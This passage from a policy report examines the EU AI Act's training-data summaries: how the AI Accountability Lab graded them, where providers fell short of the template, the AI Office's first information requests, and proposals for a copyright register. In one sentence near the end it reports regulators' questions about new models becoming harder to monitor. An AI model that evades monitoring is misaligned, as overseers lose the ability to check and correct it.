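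Much of the wording is hedged. OpenAI ticks "yes" when asked whether it trained on data from its other products, but writes that it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra". Google writes that its filtering "may" involve removing material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse content, so it is unclear whether it did so for these models. xAI, the developer of Grok, did not mention such material in the summary the lab reviewed in August.

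Anthropic's summary tells authors little about which books were used. In the field for other sources of data, the company writes that "a portion of the data corpus comes from acquired physical texts". It does not say how many texts there were or what kind, such as novels or textbooks. The template doesn't require titles here, so the answer may well be enough to comply despite its lack of detail.

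The large developers' summaries contain some information that their 2025 passages lacked. OpenAI states that it did not train GPT-6 Astra on people's exchanges with that model, but did use data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex. It also names its earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. Maynard considers the answers on user data the most revealing part of the form because providers differ on them. Nearly all providers use public datasets, so the answer about those does little to distinguish them.

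He found the size bands much less informative. Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, are both in the top band for text, which covers anything over 10 trillion tokens. Bielik is in the middle band, so the bands distinguish it from those two models, but they don't show differences between models within the top band.

### How far the grades can be trusted

A low grade does not prove that a provider broke the law. A provider could answer everything the law requires and still lose points, because Blankvoort and colleagues count the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward providers that volunteer more. The lab also chose the weights by its own judgment. One evaluator scored each of the first five documents and a second checked the result. They recorded no disagreements, which is reassuring, but the second evaluator did not score the documents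 independently.

A high grade does not prove that a summary is true, because the AI Accountability Lab assumes that answers are correct unless the summary contradicts itself. Maynard likewise notes that every answer in his dataset is reported by the provider.

The grades also depend heavily on whether the section on scraped data applies. In the January review, most of that section's questions did not apply to Apertus or SmolLM3, and both received 100% for transparency there. Bria AI reported that it trained only on licensed data, and the template asks very little about such data. Among the first four proper summaries, only Bielik's lost points in this section, scoring 83.78% for transparency and 51.46% for usefulness. It is uncertain whether the section applied even to Bielik, because Maynard recorded that its developers did no crawling of their own.

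The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) found the summary for version 1.5 of Apertus to be largely of the same standard as the first. But the institute said it had used crawlers and left the details blank, so the summary scored 2.35% for transparency and 0% for usefulness in the section on scraped data. This lowered its overall scores to 54.24% for transparency (a C) and 60.99% for usefulness (a C+), compared with an A and an A+ for the first version. The drop implies that the scraped data section accounts for roughly two-fifths of all the points when it applies.

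That share depends on how the lab adds up the points. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the section scores, which would have given Apertus 1.5 about 83% for transparency, a B+. The published figure fits the formula on the lab's methodology page, which divides all points earned by all points available. By December the tracker showed a B+ and an A+ for the same model, with no explanation beside the grades. The institute may have corrected its summary, or the lab may have changed its scoring.

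The August evaluation seems inconsistent on synthetic data too. The institute also ticked "yes" there without giving details, yet the lab awarded the section 100%.

The gap between open and large developers partly reflects how much each has to disclose. An open developer that uses only public datasets has an easier form to fill in and less to keep secret. Comparing them within a single section that both must complete is fairer. In the section on public datasets, Apertus 1.5 scored 100% for transparency and Claude Opus 5 scored 36.13%, a difference that comes from what the providers chose to name.

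Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the method with copyright holders, privacy groups, providers or the AI Office. A high usefulness grade therefore reflects what the lab thinks people could do with a summary. Nobody has yet shown that a rightsholder enforced a claim with one.

The reviewers were not neutral in the dispute over the template. Mozilla funded the paper, and its co-author Gahntz leads the Mozilla Foundation's AI policy work. He also wrote the more demanding 2024 blueprint with Warso and Keller, who wrote Open Future's December review. The lab discloses the funding and publishes its questions, weights and section scores, so others can check its work. It grades summaries against the Commission's template, not the blueprint. Any bias would most likely affect the weights and borderline judgments. Anyone can open the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google summaries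 and confirm that their domain fields contain no lists of websites, so bias could not explain that finding.

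## Why the summaries are thin, and what regulators have done

The summaries could be thin because the template requires too little, because providers omit required information, or because nobody could enforce the requirements during the first year. In December 2025 Open Future blamed both the template and the providers, writing that the template leaves "considerable room for ambiguity" but that major providers were not meeting "even this reduced transparency standard". A comparison of the reported faults with the template's rules supports that view.

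### Which faults the template allows

| Reported fault | What the template requires | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data known only within a very wide band | One of three bands per modality | Template |
| Licensed datasets not named | Whether licences exist, and for which modalities | Template |
| No titles of books or other works | No list of works | Template |
| No list of scraped domains | The top 10%, or fewer for small firms | Provider |
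| No crawler names | The name of each crawler | Provider |
| No summary for a new model | Publication by the day of release | Provider |
| Common Crawl named without the snapshot | A name and link for each large public dataset | Arguable |
| "May" in place of a plain statement | A general description of what the provider did | Arguable |

Better compliance would not fix the problems in the first three rows. A novelist can learn nothing about a particular book from Anthropic's remark about "acquired physical texts", and a more conscientious company could have written the same sentence.

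The providers' clearest failure is leaving out the domain lists. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filled the field meant for domain names with types of website, such as "legal and government resources", which are not domain names under any reading of the 10% rule.

Lateness, as with Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro, also belongs with the providers.

It is less clear whether Common Crawl is one dataset or many. If the whole archive counts as one, a provider can meet the template's requirements by naming it and linking to it. If each dated snapshot is a separate dataset, the provider must name every snapshot that exceeds 3% of its public text. This stricter reading could lead to less disclosure, because a provider that used 50 snapshots of equal size would not have to name any of them, since each would make up at most 2%. The ban on splitting datasets would not obviously apply, because Common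 Crawl itself releases the snapshots separately.

Google named no public datasets, which is allowed if no single dataset passed the 3% threshold. Here too, readers have no way to check whether one did.

### What providers can say in their defence

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond in August 2026 when the news site asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Providers do have some defences, though, one of them fairly good.

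Providers can point to the confusion over the 10% rule, which Bertuzzi reported and the Commission has still not cleared up. That could excuse a lopsided list but not a missing one, because every plausible reading requires a list of about the same length. A provider unsure which reading is right could pick one, state which it used, and publish the list.

Trade secrets are a more serious defence, but the Commission says the template already protects them, and it accepts gaps only for older models. A company could still argue that the template demands more than the Act allows, and could take that argument to the Court of Justice if the Commission fined it. But a company that describes types of website in the domain field isn't making that argument, and it leaves readers to notice the gap for themselves.

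Providers' best defence is that a recent release may not count as a new model. Companies often build one release on another, and a provider whose latest product is based on a model from before August 2025 can argue that the original's summary isn't due until August 2027. Before enforcement began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had to comply immediately.

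This defence is limited, because a new version of an older model still needs a summary of any data added to it. The model's age can explain why a company hasn't published a summary, but not why a published summary leaves out the domains the company scraped for the new training.

Providers' incentives may explain the thin summaries better than any of these arguments. A list of domains can give a publisher the evidence it needs to sue, and until August 2026 the AI Office could not fine a provider for withholding the list. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the timing of the first summaries.

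### The year without enforcement

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office spent its first year supporting implementation, receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges about how a company meets its duties. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, calls the supervision of that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

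The largest companies published very little under the template until July 2026, the month before the AI Office gained its powers. Neither the template nor the companies' reasons for secrecy had changed by then, so the approaching deadline most likely prompted the summaries that followed.

Enforcement powers seem to have improved the summaries' content much less, since OpenAI's September summary still listed no domains. The year's delay therefore better explains why the summaries came late than why they are thin.

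Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office still prefers to begin with compliance dialogues and to use formal powers if those fail, so the start of enforcement did not mean that fines were close. The office said the dialogues would continue and might intensify after 2 August. A company that expects several rounds of talks before any penalty has some reason to start with a vague summary and see whether anyone objects.

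### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. According to Mätzler, they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. Mätzler infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have used the first year to check whether their models count as general-purpose or pose systemic risk, write their documentation, appoint an EU representative, and either sign the Code of Practice or find another way to comply.

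Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv about the requests that week. Some were about safety at the developers of the most advanced models, including how they prevent model theft and what access they give outside evaluators. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies to explain in detail how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright, but she did not name them.

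That description leaves out any company that had published a summary without a domain list and replied politely to informal questions. The first copyright requests seem to have targeted companies that had published nothing or ignored the AI Office, not those with incomplete summaries. The AI Office may be pursuing the incomplete ones in its dialogues, which are private.

The AI Act requires every formal request to set a deadline for the reply, but Euractiv did not report what the deadline was. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not responding. Wilson Sonsini notes that inaccurate answers can also lead to fines. The AI Office can also demand access to a model, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, make the provider restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

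By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a finding or a fine over a training-data summary, or of any revision of the template. The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, but Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that these were about safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The same newsletter covers an open letter, also about safety, in which The Future Society and two other civil society groups urged EU leaders to back up the information requests with the full range of sanctions. As far as outsiders can tell, copyright is still on the AI Office's list, alongside pressing safety issues.

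Three months is a short time for this procedure, because the Commission must hear a company before fining it. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Digital Watch had also predicted a political obstacle, since strict enforcement would fall on American companies and could worsen relations with Washington.

The AI Accountability Lab's count of summaries roughly doubled between August and December. The Commission's letters may have contributed to the increase, but the lab also kept searching and companies kept releasing models, so the size of the letters' effect is unknown.

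### Proposals for new law

Before the AI Office had its powers, the European Parliament asked for far more than the template provides. On 10 March 2026, Parliament adopted a report calling for a European register that would list every copyrighted work used to train AI models and record whether the artists had opted out, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026). The vote puts political pressure on the Commission but does not bind it.

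The register would revive a demand the Commission rejected when it wrote the template, and it would go further than the French task force's request, which was mainly for web addresses. An author could search one database instead of looking for dozens of documents on company websites. Recording opt-outs beside the works would also show where a provider had used a work against its owner's wishes.

Building the register would be very hard. Copyright in the EU arises without registration, so no complete catalogue of works exists to compare training data with. Nearly every blog post and holiday photograph would qualify for an entry. The European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* cites the EU's trade secrets directive among the laws it considered. Providers would rely on that directive to resist the register.

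The Commission has started its own review. In May it called for evidence on whether rightsholders have adequate access to information about AI training data, ahead of a possible legislative proposal in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). The summary is supposed to provide much of that information, so by asking, the Commission accepted that its template might not be enough. It did so less than a year after issuing the template and before it had the power to enforce it.

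A more specific consultation followed on 29 September. The French version of the European Commission's announcement, *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, invited rightsholders, AI providers, research bodies and others to comment on copyrighted content in AI, online piracy, payments to music performers and producers, and research. The questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has a separate section on licensing and enforcing copyright in generative AI. The Commission later moved the closing date from 3 November to 10 November.

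Some of the options go well beyond disclosure. *Silence Has a Cost* (Wyber, 2026) lists new rights to demand payment for the use of works, even lawfully acquired ones, along with audits and other supervision of AI developers. Another option would let website owners identify the crawlers that visit their sites. Wyber writes for Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for access to knowledge through libraries, and opposes much of this. The rules would also cover small, public and open models, and Wyber fears that the public would pay a fourth time for research it had already funded.

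Audits deserve more attention in the debate over the template. A longer form would still contain only what a provider chose to write. An auditor with access to the data could check the answers without having to publish anything competitors could use.

Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open copyright licences, makes more modest requests about disclosure in *Key Issues* (2026), its list of points for the consultation. It asks for best practices and mechanisms to carry out the existing duty and template, and for an EU registry of opt-outs. The registry would record works whose owners have reserved their rights, a much smaller job than recording everything developers have used.

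A proposal made in early 2027 would still need agreement from the Parliament and the member states, so the 2025 template will probably still apply in August 2027, when summaries for the older models are due.

The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the law on training soon either. *Like Company v Google* is its first case on generative AI and copyright, and on 3 November Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised it not to answer the questions about training. Szpunar considered those questions hypothetical because he found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on articles from Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher. The Court does not have to follow this advice. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are already before it, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*.
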